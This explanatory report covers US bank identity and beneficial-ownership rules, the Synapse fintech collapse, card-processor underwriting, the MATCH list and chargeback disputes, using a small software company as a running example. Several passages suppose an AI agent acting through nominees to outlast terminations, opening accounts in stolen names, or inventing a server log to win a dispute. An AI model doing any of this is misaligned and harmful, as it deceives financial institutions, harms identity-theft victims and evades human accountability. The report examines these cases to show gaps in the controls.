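Under the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank must obtain the company's name, address and tax number before opening an account. The address must be a physical place of business, which for a company run from a spare room is probably the owner's home. If the company has applied for a tax number but not yet received it, the bank can open the account and collect the number later. A foreign business with no number must supply a government document certifying that it exists.

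The bank can finish verifying these details within "a reasonable time" after the account opens. It can ask for documents such as certified articles of incorporation or a business licence, compare the details with a public database or credit bureau, or check references with other banks. It is trying to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. Each bank must write down what customers may do with an account while verification is pending, and when it will refuse an applicant or close an account because verification has failed. It must also check each customer against government lists of suspected terrorists.

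A company could satisfy all of this without identifying a human. Under the rule, a bank looks into the people with authority over a company's account, such as its signatories, only when it can't verify the company in other ways.

The 2016 rule fills that gap by requiring the bank to identify the company's beneficial owners, who are everyone holding 25% or more and one person in charge. The bank collects each person's name, date of birth, address and Social Security number, or another permitted number if they aren't American. Indirect ownership counts. If the notebook owner held 60% of Holding LLC, and Holding owned half of Notebook LLC, the owner's indirect stake would be 30% and the bank would need their details. If Holding owned only 40%, the stake would be 24%, and the bank would need the owner's details only if they also ran the company.

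Bayern's pair of LLCs that own each other would have no human owner to report, but they would still have to name an executive or someone who regularly does similar work. Similarly, the rule requires nonprofit corporations to name only the person in control.

Whoever opens the account certifies these names to the best of their knowledge. The bank must then verify each person's identity, and the Code of Federal Regulations lets it use photocopies of documents to do so. But the bank can usually take the company's word for who the owners are.

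None of this requires a visit to a branch. A bank must have procedures for customers it never meets, but the US rule largely lets the bank choose the method. European rules are more specific. Under European Banking Authority guidelines that took effect in October 2023, a bank that checks applicants remotely with no employee involved should match the applicant's face to the identity document and test that a live person is in front of the camera. An American bank might do the same, or it could compare the applicant's details with a credit bureau's records. A match there shows that the person exists but is weaker evidence that the applicant is that person.

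### The order of February 2026

The 2016 rule required a bank to identify and verify a company's owners each time the company opened an account, even if it had opened another there a week earlier. FinCEN ended that requirement on 13 February 2026. A bank must now do so when a company opens its first account there, and again if the bank learns of facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question or if its own risk-based procedures require it.

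Davis Polk's *FinCEN streamlines CDD requirements, reducing compliance burden for covered financial institutions* explains that since 2018 banks had been able to reuse the information on file if the customer confirmed, in speech or writing, that it was still accurate. Now banks need that confirmation only when their own procedures call for an update. If the customer can't give it, the bank has to start the check again.

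The notebook owner will save a few minutes at most, and only by opening a second account at the same bank. A different bank would still have to run the whole check. Companies that frequently open accounts will save more.

As a result, a bank loses one regular chance to notice that a company has changed owners. If the owner sells Notebook LLC and the buyer opens a savings account for it at the same bank, the bank may have no reason to ask about ownership unless its own procedures prompt it to or somebody mentions the sale.

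Banks can still check a company's owners more often than FinCEN requires, and some may have to. DLA Piper's *FinCEN issues exceptive relief from beneficial ownership identification and verification requirements* (2026) points out that US sanctions automatically cover any company in which sanctioned people together own 50% or more. A bank that breaks sanctions is liable even if it didn't know who the owners were. FinCEN can also revoke the order at its discretion. Other agencies, not FinCEN, examine banks, and they could in theory still object if a bank stopped asking about ownership.

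The order came while the Treasury was dismantling the national ownership registry. Congress had intended the registry to eventually relieve banks of some of this work, and had told FinCEN to remove duplication from the bank rule. Instead, the registry and the banks now both collect less ownership information. The order is easy to defend on its own, because asking the same company the same questions twice in a month was wasteful with or without a registry. But the check at the first account matters more without the registry.

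### Apps, middleware and partner banks

Many online businesses never deal with a bank directly. They use an app from a financial technology company, or *fintech*, that has no banking licence and offers accounts through a bank that does. The industry calls this *banking-as-a-service*. In a typical arrangement with a middleman, the notebook company's account would work like this:

1. The owner applies in the app, which collects the company's details and the identity documents of the people behind it.
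2. The app connects to a *middleware* company, whose software links many apps to several banks.
3. A *partner bank* holds the money, often in one pooled account "for the benefit of" all the app's customers.
4. The middleware keeps a ledger of how much of the pool belongs to each customer. If the company pays a $500 printing bill, the ledger entry for Notebook LLC falls by $500. The bank's balance for the pool falls by $500 too, but the bank may not have its own record of whose money it was.

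The app may do the identity check, but the bank is still responsible for it. A bank can formally rely on another firm's checks only if a federal regulator supervises that firm and the firm certifies each year that it is doing them, conditions that most apps would not meet.

The arrangement also depends on the ledger matching the bank's balance. If the ledger shows that customers own $10 million but the pool contains only $9 million, nobody can tell from the bank's records whose money is missing.

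### The collapse of Synapse

Synapse Financial Technologies, a Californian middleware company, kept ledgers of this kind. American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims* lists the savings app Yotta, the crypto investing app Juno and the teen banking app Copper among its clients. Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024, and customers lost access to their money in May.

Four banks held the pooled funds, $219 million in total: AMG National Trust had $110 million, Lineage Bank $62 million, Evolve Bank & Trust $47 million and American Bank about $43,000. According to *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout* (Mikula, 2025), early court filings put the amount owed to customers at about $265 million. Synapse's records did not match the banks', so the banks had to work out what belonged to whom before they could pay anyone in full.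 The court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), could not do it for them because Synapse had no employees left and no money for an independent reconciliation.

The problem predated the bankruptcy. Mikula found that in November 2022 an Evolve employee emailed Synapse about discrepancies of hundreds of millions of dollars between Synapse's ledgers and what Evolve believed it held. Evolve still received clean audit opinions for every year from 2021 to 2024. Todd Baker of Columbia University told Mikula that this wasn't surprising, because an accounting audit isn't designed to capture such risks directly.

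The companies involved disagree about where the money went. Evolve blames errors in Synapse's ledger for the whole problem, Banking Dive reports, while Synapse's former chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, blames Evolve's technology. Pathak also points to the period when Mercury, a banking app for start-ups, moved its customers off Synapse. The other three banks accuse Evolve of failing to provide records. Yotta also sued Evolve, but a federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 without deciding who lost the money. The judge ruled that Yotta should have included Synapse as a defendant, according to Bloomberg Government's *Evolve Bank Dodges Yotta Suit Over Synapse-Linked Funds Misuse* (2026).

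Estimates of the shortfall also vary. The trustee put it at $65 million to $95 million. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), citing the trustee's work, put it at $60 million to $90 million. Finra, which regulates brokers, alleged a discrepancy of about $92 million at a single bank, apparently Evolve. All exceed the $46 million difference between the early court figures.

How much customers got back depended largely on which app they had used and which bank held their money. *Chapter 11 Twelfth Status Report* (McWilliams, 2024) reports that AMG had paid the full balances it held for more than 85,000 customers of 12 apps. By 12 November 2024, the four banks together had paid out, or begun paying out, $187 million, which was 85% of what they held but about 70% of the $265 million. Evolve told some customers that it held considerably less for them than Synapse's ledger showed.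 A Yotta saver named Morris waited from May until November to learn that she would receive $500 of her savings, according to Fortune (2025).

The trustee knew of no shortfall in a much smaller group of accounts, which held about $6.5 million in ordinary demand deposits outside the pools. This suggests the problem was in the pooled accounts and their ledgers, although such a small sum is limited evidence.

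### Why deposit insurance did not pay

The FDIC insures deposits against bank failure. Synapse was not a bank, and its partner banks stayed open, so the insurance did not apply.

Deposit insurance can cover customers whose money is pooled in one account. Hill (2024), in *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, explains that the FDIC has offered "pass-through" insurance since 1933. If a bank fails, the FDIC bases coverage on who owns the money in an account, whatever name the account is in. Pass-through insurance could therefore have protected Yotta's customers if Evolve had failed, but the FDIC would have needed to know how much of the pool belonged to each of them. In the case of Synapse's customers, no bank had failed and there were no reliable records of who owned what.

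The compensation so far comes from fines the CFPB collected in other cases. In August 2025 the CFPB accused Synapse of failing to keep adequate records, and in September a court approved a settlement with a nominal $1 penalty that let the CFPB use those fines to compensate customers. In November it set aside $46,248,291 for them. That amount almost exactly matches the gap reported in the early court filings, though Mikula notes that this may be a coincidence, and it is well below most estimates of the shortfall.

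As of August 2026, Synapse was not in the CFPB's *Payments to harmed consumers by case*, which lists the cases the agency is paying. Payments from the fund had therefore probably not begun, more than two years after customers lost access. By Mikula's count, the CFPB took an average of 682 days from final judgment to first payment in earlier cases. At that pace, the first Synapse payments would arrive in July 2027.

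### The regulators' response

In September 2024 the FDIC proposed a rule requiring banks to keep accurate records of who owns the money in pooled accounts. Martin Gruenberg, then its chairman, said that banks should be able to pay depositors even if a third party such as Synapse failed. An executive at each bank would have had to sign a certificate every year stating that the bank had implemented and tested its record-keeping, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). The bank would also have reported how much money its pooled accounts held and how many people and firms owned it.

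All five FDIC board members voted to put the proposal forward, but the two Republicans had concerns. One of them, Travis Hill, now chairs the agency. In March 2025 the FDIC dropped several other proposals, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025) noted that the agency had not withdrawn this one or said what it would do with it. The FDIC's later *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* does not include it among the main rules planned for the coming year. The proposal appears to be still pending and unlikely to be adopted soon. A newer and separate FDIC proposal, from 17 November 2026, concerns how banks can pay fintechs to run certain deposit programmes.

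Synapse collapsed because it lost track of customers' money. The proposal would have addressed that, but stricter *onboarding* (the checks on new customers) would not have. Lineage accepted an FDIC order in June 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. The terms listed in PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026) include some on profits, capital and problem loans, but none on how the bank checks new customers.

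Partner banks don't generally publish how many applicants they turn away, so it is difficult to tell whether they have tightened onboarding on their own. The official requirements, however, have become looser. *Update from the Prudential Regulators* (Hill, 2026) describes two changes. Since June 2025, banks have been able to collect only the last four digits of a customer's tax number and get the full number verified through a trusted third party. In August 2025, the FDIC began letting the banks it supervises open accounts with pre-filled information, including details that a third party already holds. These changes reduce how much an applicant has to type, but the applicant must still be an identifiable person.

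### When the named human does nothing

The notebook owner could pass every check, give an AI agent access to the account and stop paying attention. The agent would then choose the suppliers, pay the bills and move the savings, but the bank's file would still name the owner as the person in control.

The certificate the owner gave the bank may be true. The 2016 rule requires an individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the company. It lists a managing member as an example and sets no minimum amount of managing. An owner who could overrule the agent or cut off its access arguably has that responsibility, even if they never do either. A nominee without those powers does not, and anyone who knowingly named such a person would be deceiving the bank. But the bank would have little to distinguish the two cases, since both would involve a genuine passport, a plausible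 job title and no calls from the person named.

Neither rule generally requires the bank to ask who sends the instructions, so a bank does not have to do anything merely because software sends them all. Some providers welcome instructions from software, including Meow, which lets software agents open accounts for willing customers.

The bank has a continuing duty to understand what the account is for, monitor it for suspicious transactions, and update its customer information, including information about owners, when the risk justifies it. Notebook LLC takes in about $55,000 a year, or $4,600 a month. If it received $50,000 in one week and sent it to a crypto exchange the next day, the bank ought to notice. If the agent kept collecting money from notebook sales and paying the printer, the bank would probably notice nothing, because it monitors for unusual payments and these would be ordinary.

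If activity looks suspicious, the bank may have to file a *suspicious activity report* with FinCEN, normally within 30 days. This generally applies to transactions of $5,000 or more that the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect involve criminal money, aim to evade anti-money-laundering rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. DLA Piper notes that this is a lower threshold than the one for rechecking a company's owners, which requires the bank to know of facts that cast doubt on what it was told. A bank could therefore have to report activity on an account before it has to recheck who controls the company.

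A bank may also suspect that the named controller is a front. In answers to banks' questions reposted by regalert.today, FinCEN tells banks to consider refusing the account, closing it or filing a report if a customer seems to be evading the ownership rules, so the decision is left to the bank.

The simplest test would be to call the owner and ask what the company does. Banks have sometimes been reluctant to question customers because it is illegal to reveal that a suspicious activity report exists. Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026) explains that in September 2026 FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed that banks can ask about the purpose of a payment or the source of funds. An owner who hadn't looked at the business for a year might answer badly, and a nominee might not recognise the company's name. But the regulators' statement did not require banks to call, and a bank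 has little reason to use an employee's time on a small account with steady sales.

Regulators may change how they judge this monitoring. The FDIC proposed new standards for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes in 2026 and took comments until 9 June. Hill had told the Senate in February that the aim was to focus on what the programmes achieve rather than on technical compliance. Banks could then spend less time on low-value reports and more on accounts that look odd, but they would still find nothing suspicious in an honest business with an idle owner.

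## The merchant: how card processors approve, watch and terminate a business

If Notebook LLC fails, its card processor may have to refund the company's customers with its own money, whereas a bank that holds the company's deposits loses little. The processor therefore has a financial reason, as well as the legal ones, to find out who is behind the business.

### From the buyer's card to the seller's account

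Suppose a customer uses a Mastercard to buy one of the company's $20 software licences. The *issuer* is the bank that gave the customer the card, and the *acquirer* is the bank that gives merchants access to Mastercard's network. OCC's *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, explains how the sale goes through:

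1. The company's website sends the card details and the amount to the acquirer, which forwards them through the network to the issuer.
2. The issuer approves or declines the payment, depending on the state of the customer's account, and its answer travels back the same way.
3. The issuer sends the money through the network to the acquirer and bills the customer.
4. The acquirer pays the company, minus fees.

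Small online businesses often don't deal directly with an acquirer. They sign up with a *payment facilitator* such as Stripe, which takes on merchants under its own arrangement with an acquirer. The acquirer remains responsible to the card network for what the facilitator and its merchants do. Stripe's *Reserves* uses a fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents in its examples. At that rate, Stripe would keep 88 cents of the $20.

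### Why a merchant account is a form of credit

The merchant may be paid within days, but the customer can challenge the payment for much longer. Federal rules give credit card holders 60 days after they receive their statement, and the networks may allow more. If the issuer sides with the customer, it takes the money back through a *chargeback*. The acquirer recovers the amount from the merchant if it can and otherwise bears the loss. According to the OCC handbook, this exposure can last up to 180 days.

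Notebook LLC takes about $2,500 a month by card. If it collapsed owing refunds on every sale from the past six months, the bill would be $15,000. Stripe would have to cover it, or the acquirer if Stripe couldn't. The risk is much like that of an unsecured loan. The OCC (1992) told banks that they would probably rank as unsecured creditors if a merchant went bankrupt before filling its orders. A fraudulent merchant can generate hundreds of thousands of dollars in chargebacks a day, and the 2014 handbook warns that such losses can make a bank fail.

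*Underwriting*, the review a processor does before accepting a merchant, therefore resembles the review of a loan application. The processor wants to know how long customers wait for what they have bought, because they won't complain about a missing delivery until it is due. A licence that arrives by email within a minute is safer for the processor than an airline ticket or a gym membership. The processor also checks whether the merchant could afford to pay refunds. The OCC expects banks to get financial information about the business, credit reports on the main person behind it and, if available, recent statements from its previous processor. A new LLC has no previous processor and no credit history, so its owner's record may be the only one to look at.

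Many acquirers review small, low-risk merchants only lightly, but Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) sets a minimum. The acquirer or facilitator must collect and verify the information it needs to identify the company and its principal owners, and screen for sanctions. It must also make sure someone searches Mastercard's database of terminated merchants. Mastercard can charge an acquirer up to $500,000 a year if it doesn't correct failings in its screening.

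### What Stripe asks a US company for

The representative who opens a company's Stripe account has to be human, since Stripe asks for a date of birth and part of a personal tax number. A foreign representative without a US tax number can give one from their own country, with documents confirming that they aren't a US taxpayer. Unless its shares are publicly traded, the company also has to list its beneficial owners, who are human too. If a company doesn't say what kind it is, Stripe assumes it is private and asks for its owners.

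The tax number, bank account and website can all belong to the company. According to Stripe's *Verify your bank account ownership*, the name on the bank account must match the Stripe account, though a single-owner LLC can use an account in its representative's name. The website must be reachable, and its business information must match what the company told Stripe.

An AI agent could build the website and enter all the other information, but the company has a tax number and a bank account only because its owner has already identified themselves to the IRS and the bank.

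Once the account is open, Stripe readily works with software agents. It offers a plug-in that gives an agent live data from the account, and Stripe (2026) announced that businesses could run its Treasury accounts, which hold and move money, through services such as ChatGPT. The same announcement introduced a wallet that lets people's agents pay for things, but the person approves each payment.

### Fast sign-up and later checks

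Sign-up can be quick because much of the checking comes later. A platform that signs up merchants through Stripe, such as a website builder, can ask for everything at the start or only for what is immediately due. Further requirements usually take effect after a certain time or sales volume. Stripe may then verify the company's tax number, or ask for a scan of an identity document or proof of address, such as a utility bill from the last six months. If the required information doesn't arrive in time, Stripe pauses the merchant's charges or payouts.

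An account opened with invented details might therefore work for a while, but if Stripe pauses payouts, it holds the money instead of sending it to the operator.

A payout pause stops all payouts until the merchant answers. A *reserve* holds back only a share of the money for a set time, to cover future refunds and chargebacks. Stripe bases the size on the merchant's industry, payment activity, finances, and rates of refunds and disputes. It releases all the money in a *fixed reserve* on one date, while in a *rolling reserve* it releases the money held from each sale after a set number of days. It can also move part of the merchant's existing balance into reserve.

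Suppose a processor imposes a 10% rolling reserve of 180 days on Notebook LLC, which sells 125 licences a month for a total of $2,500. If we treat a month as 30 days and ignore fees, the processor withholds $250 in each of the first six months and holds $1,500 by the end of the sixth. In the seventh month it withholds another $250 but releases the first month's $250, so the company's income returns to normal while the processor still holds $1,500. If the company closed, it would wait up to 180 days for the last of the money.

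Stripe's examples subtract the fee first, which would reduce the reserve to $1,434. Stripe normally holds money for only 30 to 90 days, and PayPal's *Rolling reserves* gives a range of 30 to 120 days for its processor, Braintree. A 180-day reserve is fairly cautious, but it matches the OCC's estimate of how long an acquirer can be exposed.

The $1,500 would refund 75 customers, or one in ten of those who bought a licence in the previous six months. A reserve is one of the few protections here that work as well against software as against people, because an agent can lose a deposit even though it can't go to prison. But honest new businesses have to do without the money when they probably need it most. Stripe reviews each reserve a few days before it expires and may extend it. Some merchants can appeal.

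Card networks have recently asked processors to watch new merchants more closely. Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?* explains that before a new merchant can take a Mastercard payment, processors must now scan its website and look for signs that it is processing somebody else's sales. Since July 2026, Mastercard has also required acquirers and facilitators to start investigating within 72 hours if a merchant shows certain signs of a scam. If they confirm the scam, they must stop the merchant from taking Mastercard.

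Checkout.com's *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?* lists the signs of a scam for merchants with less than six months of history and more than 500 transactions a month. They include a high combined rate of refunds and chargebacks, and reports from two issuers that someone manipulated a cardholder into paying. Notebook LLC makes too few sales for these rules to apply. They concern how a business treats its customers, so an honest shop run entirely by an agent should have no trouble with them.

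Mastercard is stricter than bank regulators about changes of ownership. An acquirer must repeat its screening if it suspects that a merchant has changed owners, whereas a bank can generally wait for firmer evidence.

### Termination and the MATCH list

A processor can close the account of a merchant it no longer wants. The merchant could then apply to a competitor that doesn't know about the problem, so Mastercard runs a shared database called MATCH (Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants). According to Mastercard's *MATCH Pro*, which describes the current version, acquirers must search the database before they sign a merchant. If they terminate a merchant for any of 11 reasons, they must add it to the database within five days, and other acquirers can see the entry immediately.

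| Reason for listing | What the acquirer believes happened |
|---|---|
| Account data compromise | Card details leaked through the merchant and criminals used them |
| Transaction laundering | The merchant put through card sales that its agreement did not cover |
| Excessive chargebacks | Customers reversed too many payments |
| Excessive fraud | Too large a share of the merchant's sales was fraudulent |
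| Coercion | A cardholder paid because of threats, violence or theft |
| Questionable Merchant Audit Program | The merchant met Mastercard's criteria for a questionable merchant |
| Liquidation or insolvency | The merchant could not pay its debts, or soon would be unable to |
| Violation of standards | The merchant broke Mastercard's rules for accepting cards |
| Data security noncompliance | The merchant fell short of the card industry's security standard |
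| Illegal transactions | The merchant made illegal sales |
| Identity theft | Somebody used a stolen identity to open the account |

Some of the reasons for listing a merchant involve no dishonesty. An owner whose business ran out of money can end up on the list, and so can one whose website was hacked. Closing the account first doesn't help, because the acquirer must still add the merchant if one of the reasons applies.

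The list covers people as well as companies. An entry can name up to five *principal owners*, and Mastercard checks applicants against these owners' names, home addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, dates of birth, driver's licences and social security numbers. A match on social security number alone, or on first and last name, is enough to produce an alert. The search also finds names that sound alike or differ by a likely typing error, such as "Lee" and "Leigh". The acquirer then has to work out whether the applicant is the person on the list.

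This makes it much harder to start again with a new company. A new LLC has a new name, tax number and bank account, but its owner has the same date of birth and social security number. If one person owned 20 companies, a listing for one of them could make it difficult for the other 19 to get new card accounts. It could also affect their existing accounts, because Mastercard alerts an acquirer if a matching merchant is added to the list within a year of the acquirer's search. An acquirer that signed one of the companies three years ago would not get an alert.

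Entries stay on the list for five years. Mastercard presents MATCH as a source of information about risk and allows acquirers to accept a listed merchant, but for a small online shop a listing works more like a ban. The Green Sheet's *Mastercard Alert to Control High Risk Merchants (MATCH) Pro* reports that many acquirers refuse listed merchants whatever the reason for the listing, and that merchants who do find a processor pay much more. A listing generally rules out Stripe as well.

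Getting off the list early is difficult. Mastercard removes an entry if the acquirer says it was a mistake, or if a merchant listed for poor data security has since met the standard. Stripe's *Terminated merchant files* warns that a merchant listed for excessive chargebacks stays on the list even if it later wins those disputes. Visa has a similar database, which also keeps entries for five years. Only the bank that made an entry can correct it.

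Merchants are sometimes listed by mistake. The OCC noted in 2014 that acquirers often listed merchants for technical violations that had little to do with risk. The Green Sheet describes one merchant that was listed over the business name on customers' statements, then removed after showing that the firms handling its payments had approved those exact settings. Merchants have since gained the right to know why they were listed and to get an answer to a removal request within 30 days, but the acquirer that listed them still largely controls the decision.

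The identity theft code can hurt someone who never had a business. If an agent opened an account in a stolen name and the acquirer found out, the victim's details could go on the list. Mastercard tells acquirers to take extra care with these entries because the real person may know nothing about them, and Stripe will consider an applicant who can prove they were the victim. But the victim would first have to discover the listing, perhaps when a processor turned them down.

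### Selling through a merchant of record

A software seller doesn't need a merchant account if it uses a *merchant of record*, such as Paddle, which resells the product and is legally the seller in each card sale. If Notebook LLC sold its licences this way, customers would see the service's name on their card statements. The service would collect and pay sales taxes, give refunds and respond to disputes, then send Notebook LLC what was left after its fee. The owner and any agent working for them would have far less to do.

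Using a merchant of record removes a good deal of work, but the owner would still have to prove who they are, to that firm instead of to a card processor. The merchant of record has its own acquirer, and it would be liable for the chargebacks if one of its sellers turned out to be a fraud. Enough chargebacks could put it on MATCH. It therefore has to verify its sellers and check what they sell, much as Stripe would, and it will usually want the right to recover refunds from them.

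### When a terminated owner comes back under another name

Suppose Stripe closes Notebook LLC's account and the owner goes on the MATCH list. Two months later the owner's cousin forms Paper LLC, which sells the same software, and applies to another processor.

The cousin may really have bought the business and be running it herself. A search could still produce an alert if she kept the old web address or phone number, because one matching detail is enough. The processor would have to look into the alert, but could accept her.

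If the cousin is only lending her name, the application is false. Mastercard's definition of a principal owner covers anyone who owns, controls or has rights to the merchant or its account, including someone who runs the business through a relative. The processor may also ask whether the business has had other merchant accounts and why they ended, and she would then have to lie about that too.

Or the cousin might already have a shop of her own and run the owner's sales through its account. This is *transaction laundering*, also known as factoring. In 1992 the OCC was already warning banks about merchants who submitted sales for others whose past records kept them from getting their own accounts. A merchant of record isn't laundering transactions, because it is the actual seller and its acquirer knows what it sells. The cousin would be passing off the owner's sales as her own, and she could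 be listed for five years herself.

In all of these cases, the networks' rules are meant to catch whoever controls the business. But the database can only compare details, so it is little help when a real person with a clean record agrees to stand in. The processor would have to notice something about the business itself, such as a familiar website or sales that don't fit the shop supposedly making them. Mastercard's new scans are designed to find this sort of clue.

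An AI agent that operated through nominees would be even harder to exclude. MATCH has fields for an owner's date of birth and driver's licence, and the agent has neither. Each termination would shut one nominee out of most card processing for five years, but the agent could continue as long as it found other people willing to sign.

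## The party to a dispute: chargebacks, refunds and complaints

Notebook LLC will face disputes even if it treats its customers well. Some buyers don't recognise a charge on their statement, and others try to get their money back without asking the seller first. Ishan Virk, who leads Stripe's dispute products, says in the company's *Turning disputes into recovered revenue* that about one in eight consumers admit to disputing a legitimate charge.

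### One disputed licence

Suppose a customer buys a $20 software licence and tells her bank three months later that she never bought it. Card networks typically allow disputes for 120 days after the payment, according to Stripe's *How disputes work*, although Virk says some arrive as late as 540 days after it. Her bank, the issuer, files the dispute under a *reason code* that identifies the type of claim. Stripe's *Dispute reason code categories* groups the networks' codes by type of claim and the evidence needed to challenge it, so software can look up which evidence to send.

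Before anyone at the company has read the claim, the network debits Stripe, and Stripe debits the company's balance for the $20 plus a dispute fee ($15 in Virk's presentation). The company can then no longer settle the dispute with an ordinary refund. Stripe sends notice by email and as a message the company's software can read.

The company usually has 7 to 21 days to respond, depending on the network, and loses automatically if it misses the deadline. It can accept the dispute, which is irreversible, or contest it. According to Stripe's *Respond to disputes*, the company can submit evidence only once. Issuers don't open links, play recordings or call for more information when asked, so having a person available by phone wouldn't help. For a software licence, good evidence might include the email that delivered the licence key and server logs showing its use. An agent running the shop would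 have both and could submit them through Stripe's API. The steps Stripe lists include no signature or identity check.

The issuer then has 60 to 75 days to decide, and Stripe has no influence over the result. If every step took its usual maximum time, the company would learn the outcome about seven months after the sale. Some disputes can't be contested. France's Cartes Bancaires network, for example, requires stronger evidence from cardholders at the start but doesn't let merchants respond.

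Nothing so far requires a human at the company, and there may not be one at the bank either. Virk says issuing banks increasingly use software to read and assess evidence, while merchants build agents to write it.

### Arbitration

The issuer's decision is usually final, but some disputes go further. Under Mastercard's process, an issuer that rejects the merchant's evidence can file for *pre-arbitration* within 45 days of receiving it, according to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Process*. The payment company payabl. says the acquirer has ten days to respond. Software can also handle this step, as PPRO, which connects businesses to payment methods, lets a merchant's system receive the filing and accept or challenge it.

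If neither side concedes, Mastercard rules on the case. Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Arbitration* describes a Mastercard representative examining the evidence, so a human probably takes part at this stage, but the merchant doesn't have to send anybody.

The loser of an arbitration pays $500 in fees, according to Chargebacks911, while Adyen, another processor, warns merchants of a fee of up to $600. With a $500 fee, Notebook LLC would need a better than 96% chance of winning to justify arbitration over a $20 licence. Visa relies more on automation. According to Stripe's *Chargeback arbitration*, Visa issues an automated decision if the issuer rejects the merchant's response, and the merchant can then reply only in certain circumstances, such as when it has compelling evidence.

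### How well automated responses work

Stripe already sells a service, Smart Disputes, that can contest a chargeback even if nobody at the merchant notices it. Stripe's *Set up and configure Smart Disputes* explains that the software gathers evidence from the transaction and from Stripe's own data, then submits it just before the deadline if the merchant has done nothing.

Many merchants never respond to disputes. Virk says businesses on Stripe lost $1.3 billion this way in 2025. Stripe handles more than $5 billion in disputes a year, so this could be as much as a quarter of the total. A human touchpoint at this stage would have been a poor safeguard, because the merchants were often not paying attention.

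The evidence that automated responses succeed comes mostly from the companies selling them. Virk says Smart Disputes users recovered 18% more revenue on average, and that merchants who added the evidence its AI recommended won three times as often as those who didn't. But by default the service contests only disputes that the merchant would otherwise have lost by missing the deadline, so almost any win counts as an improvement. Merchants who had a delivery record to add probably had stronger cases to begin with.

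The software is also selective. Joist, an app whose users can turn on Smart Disputes, says the service scores each dispute from one to five on its chance of success and automatically contests those that score three or more. This is sensible, but it would make the service's win rate look better than that of a person who contested everything. Stripe's *Save time and money on disputes* reports that GitHub Sponsors, which had rarely contested disputes, saved an average of 20 hours a month and recovered more revenue. None of these figures comes from a comparison between the software and a competent person answering the same disputes.

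The clearer advantage of software is that it removes most of the labor cost. Stripe's presentation values the hour it takes to contest a dispute at $35, so spending that hour to recover $20 would lose money. But Stripe also charges a second fee for contesting a dispute, again $15 in the presentation, and returns it only if the merchant wins. Even if the work were free, Notebook LLC would need about a 43% chance of winning to make contesting worthwhile. For very small sales, Stripe suggests giving up automatically and offers a ready-made rule that accepts every dispute under $15.

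The company is still responsible for what the software sends. Stripe's *Smart Disputes* makes the merchant responsible for the accuracy and completeness of the evidence. If an agent invented a server log to win back $20, the company would be responsible for the false record.

*Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, finds no clear framework for disputes in which the buyer also uses an agent. Some new payment systems keep a signed record of what the buyer authorised, but courts and regulators have not yet tested these records.

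### How the networks count disputes

Winning a dispute gets the company its $20 back but doesn't improve its record with the card networks, because Visa and Mastercard count disputes whether or not the merchant wins. They use different formulas:

- **Visa:** fraud reports plus disputes received this month, divided by payments settled this month. Visa (2025) applies this only to sales made without the physical card, which includes all online sales.
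- **Mastercard:** chargebacks received this month, divided by payments taken last month.

A merchant enters a monitoring programme only if it reaches both a minimum ratio and a minimum count. These are the current levels for a US merchant, from Stripe's *Dispute and fraud card monitoring programs*:

| Network and level | Minimum ratio | Minimum count in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Visa, non-compliant | 0.5% | 5 |
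| Visa, excessive | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Mastercard, excessive | 1.5% | 100 |
| Mastercard, high excessive | 3% | 300 |

Visa lowered its threshold for an "excessive" ratio from 2.2% to 1.5% on 1 April 2026. Mastercard's fines start at $1,000 in the second month and can rise to $200,000 a month.

Notebook LLC sells 125 licences a month by card. Two disputes in a month give it a ratio of 2 ÷ 125, or 1.6%, which is over the 1.5% threshold at both networks. But two disputes are far below the networks' minimum counts. Even if all its customers paid with Mastercard, 100 of the 125 would have to dispute their purchases to reach Mastercard's minimum.

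The minimum counts make sense for a shop this small because, with a long-run average of one dispute per 200 sales, chance alone would produce two or more disputes in about one month in eight.

Visa's lower level is easier to reach because Visa can count one fraudulent sale twice, once when the issuer reports the fraud and again when the customer disputes the payment. If all 125 customers used Visa and three of the sales were fraudulent, the count could be six and the ratio 4.8%. Visa may charge fees at this level. PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026) says that if the acquirer's ratio is too high, merchants at 0.5% or more pay $4 or $8 for each fraud report or dispute counted. Notebook LLC would then owe $24 or $48, partly because of other merchants' disputes.

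A processor can act before the networks do. Stripe's *Measuring disputes* gives 0.75% as the industry standard for excessive disputes and warns that a sudden increase can cause trouble even below that level. A single dispute puts Notebook LLC at 0.8%. Stripe says it will contact a merchant if it sees higher dispute activity, and it can also hold back a reserve. The company shouldn't treat one dispute as a crisis, but the networks' minimums don't prevent its own processor from acting.

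The most reliable way to keep the ratio down is to refund customers before a dispute becomes official. Merchants can set rules in Stripe that do this automatically, such as refunding every fraud claim under $100. Visa generally leaves these cases out of its count. Stripe can also pass on an early warning that an issuer suspects fraud. About 40% of these warnings from Visa and Mastercard turn into disputes if the merchant doesn't refund the payment. But a refund at that point doesn't erase the fraud report, which Visa still counts. Based on its analysis, Stripe favours refunding a flagged payment that is no larger than the dispute fee and advises against refunding one that is more than 35% larger. With a $15 fee, the second threshold is $20.25, so the $20 licence is a borderline case.

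### Closer monitoring of small and new merchants

From 1 April 2027, Mastercard will add a level aimed at much smaller businesses. payabl.'s *Mastercard GMAP* (2026) lists the conditions as at least five transactions, $5,000 in fraud and other chargebacks combined, and a ratio of 5%. Notebook LLC takes $2,500 a month by card, so it would reach $5,000 only if disputes over several months of sales arrived together. The existing level will keep its 100-chargeback minimum, but its ratio will fall in steps from 1.5% to 0.9% by 2031.

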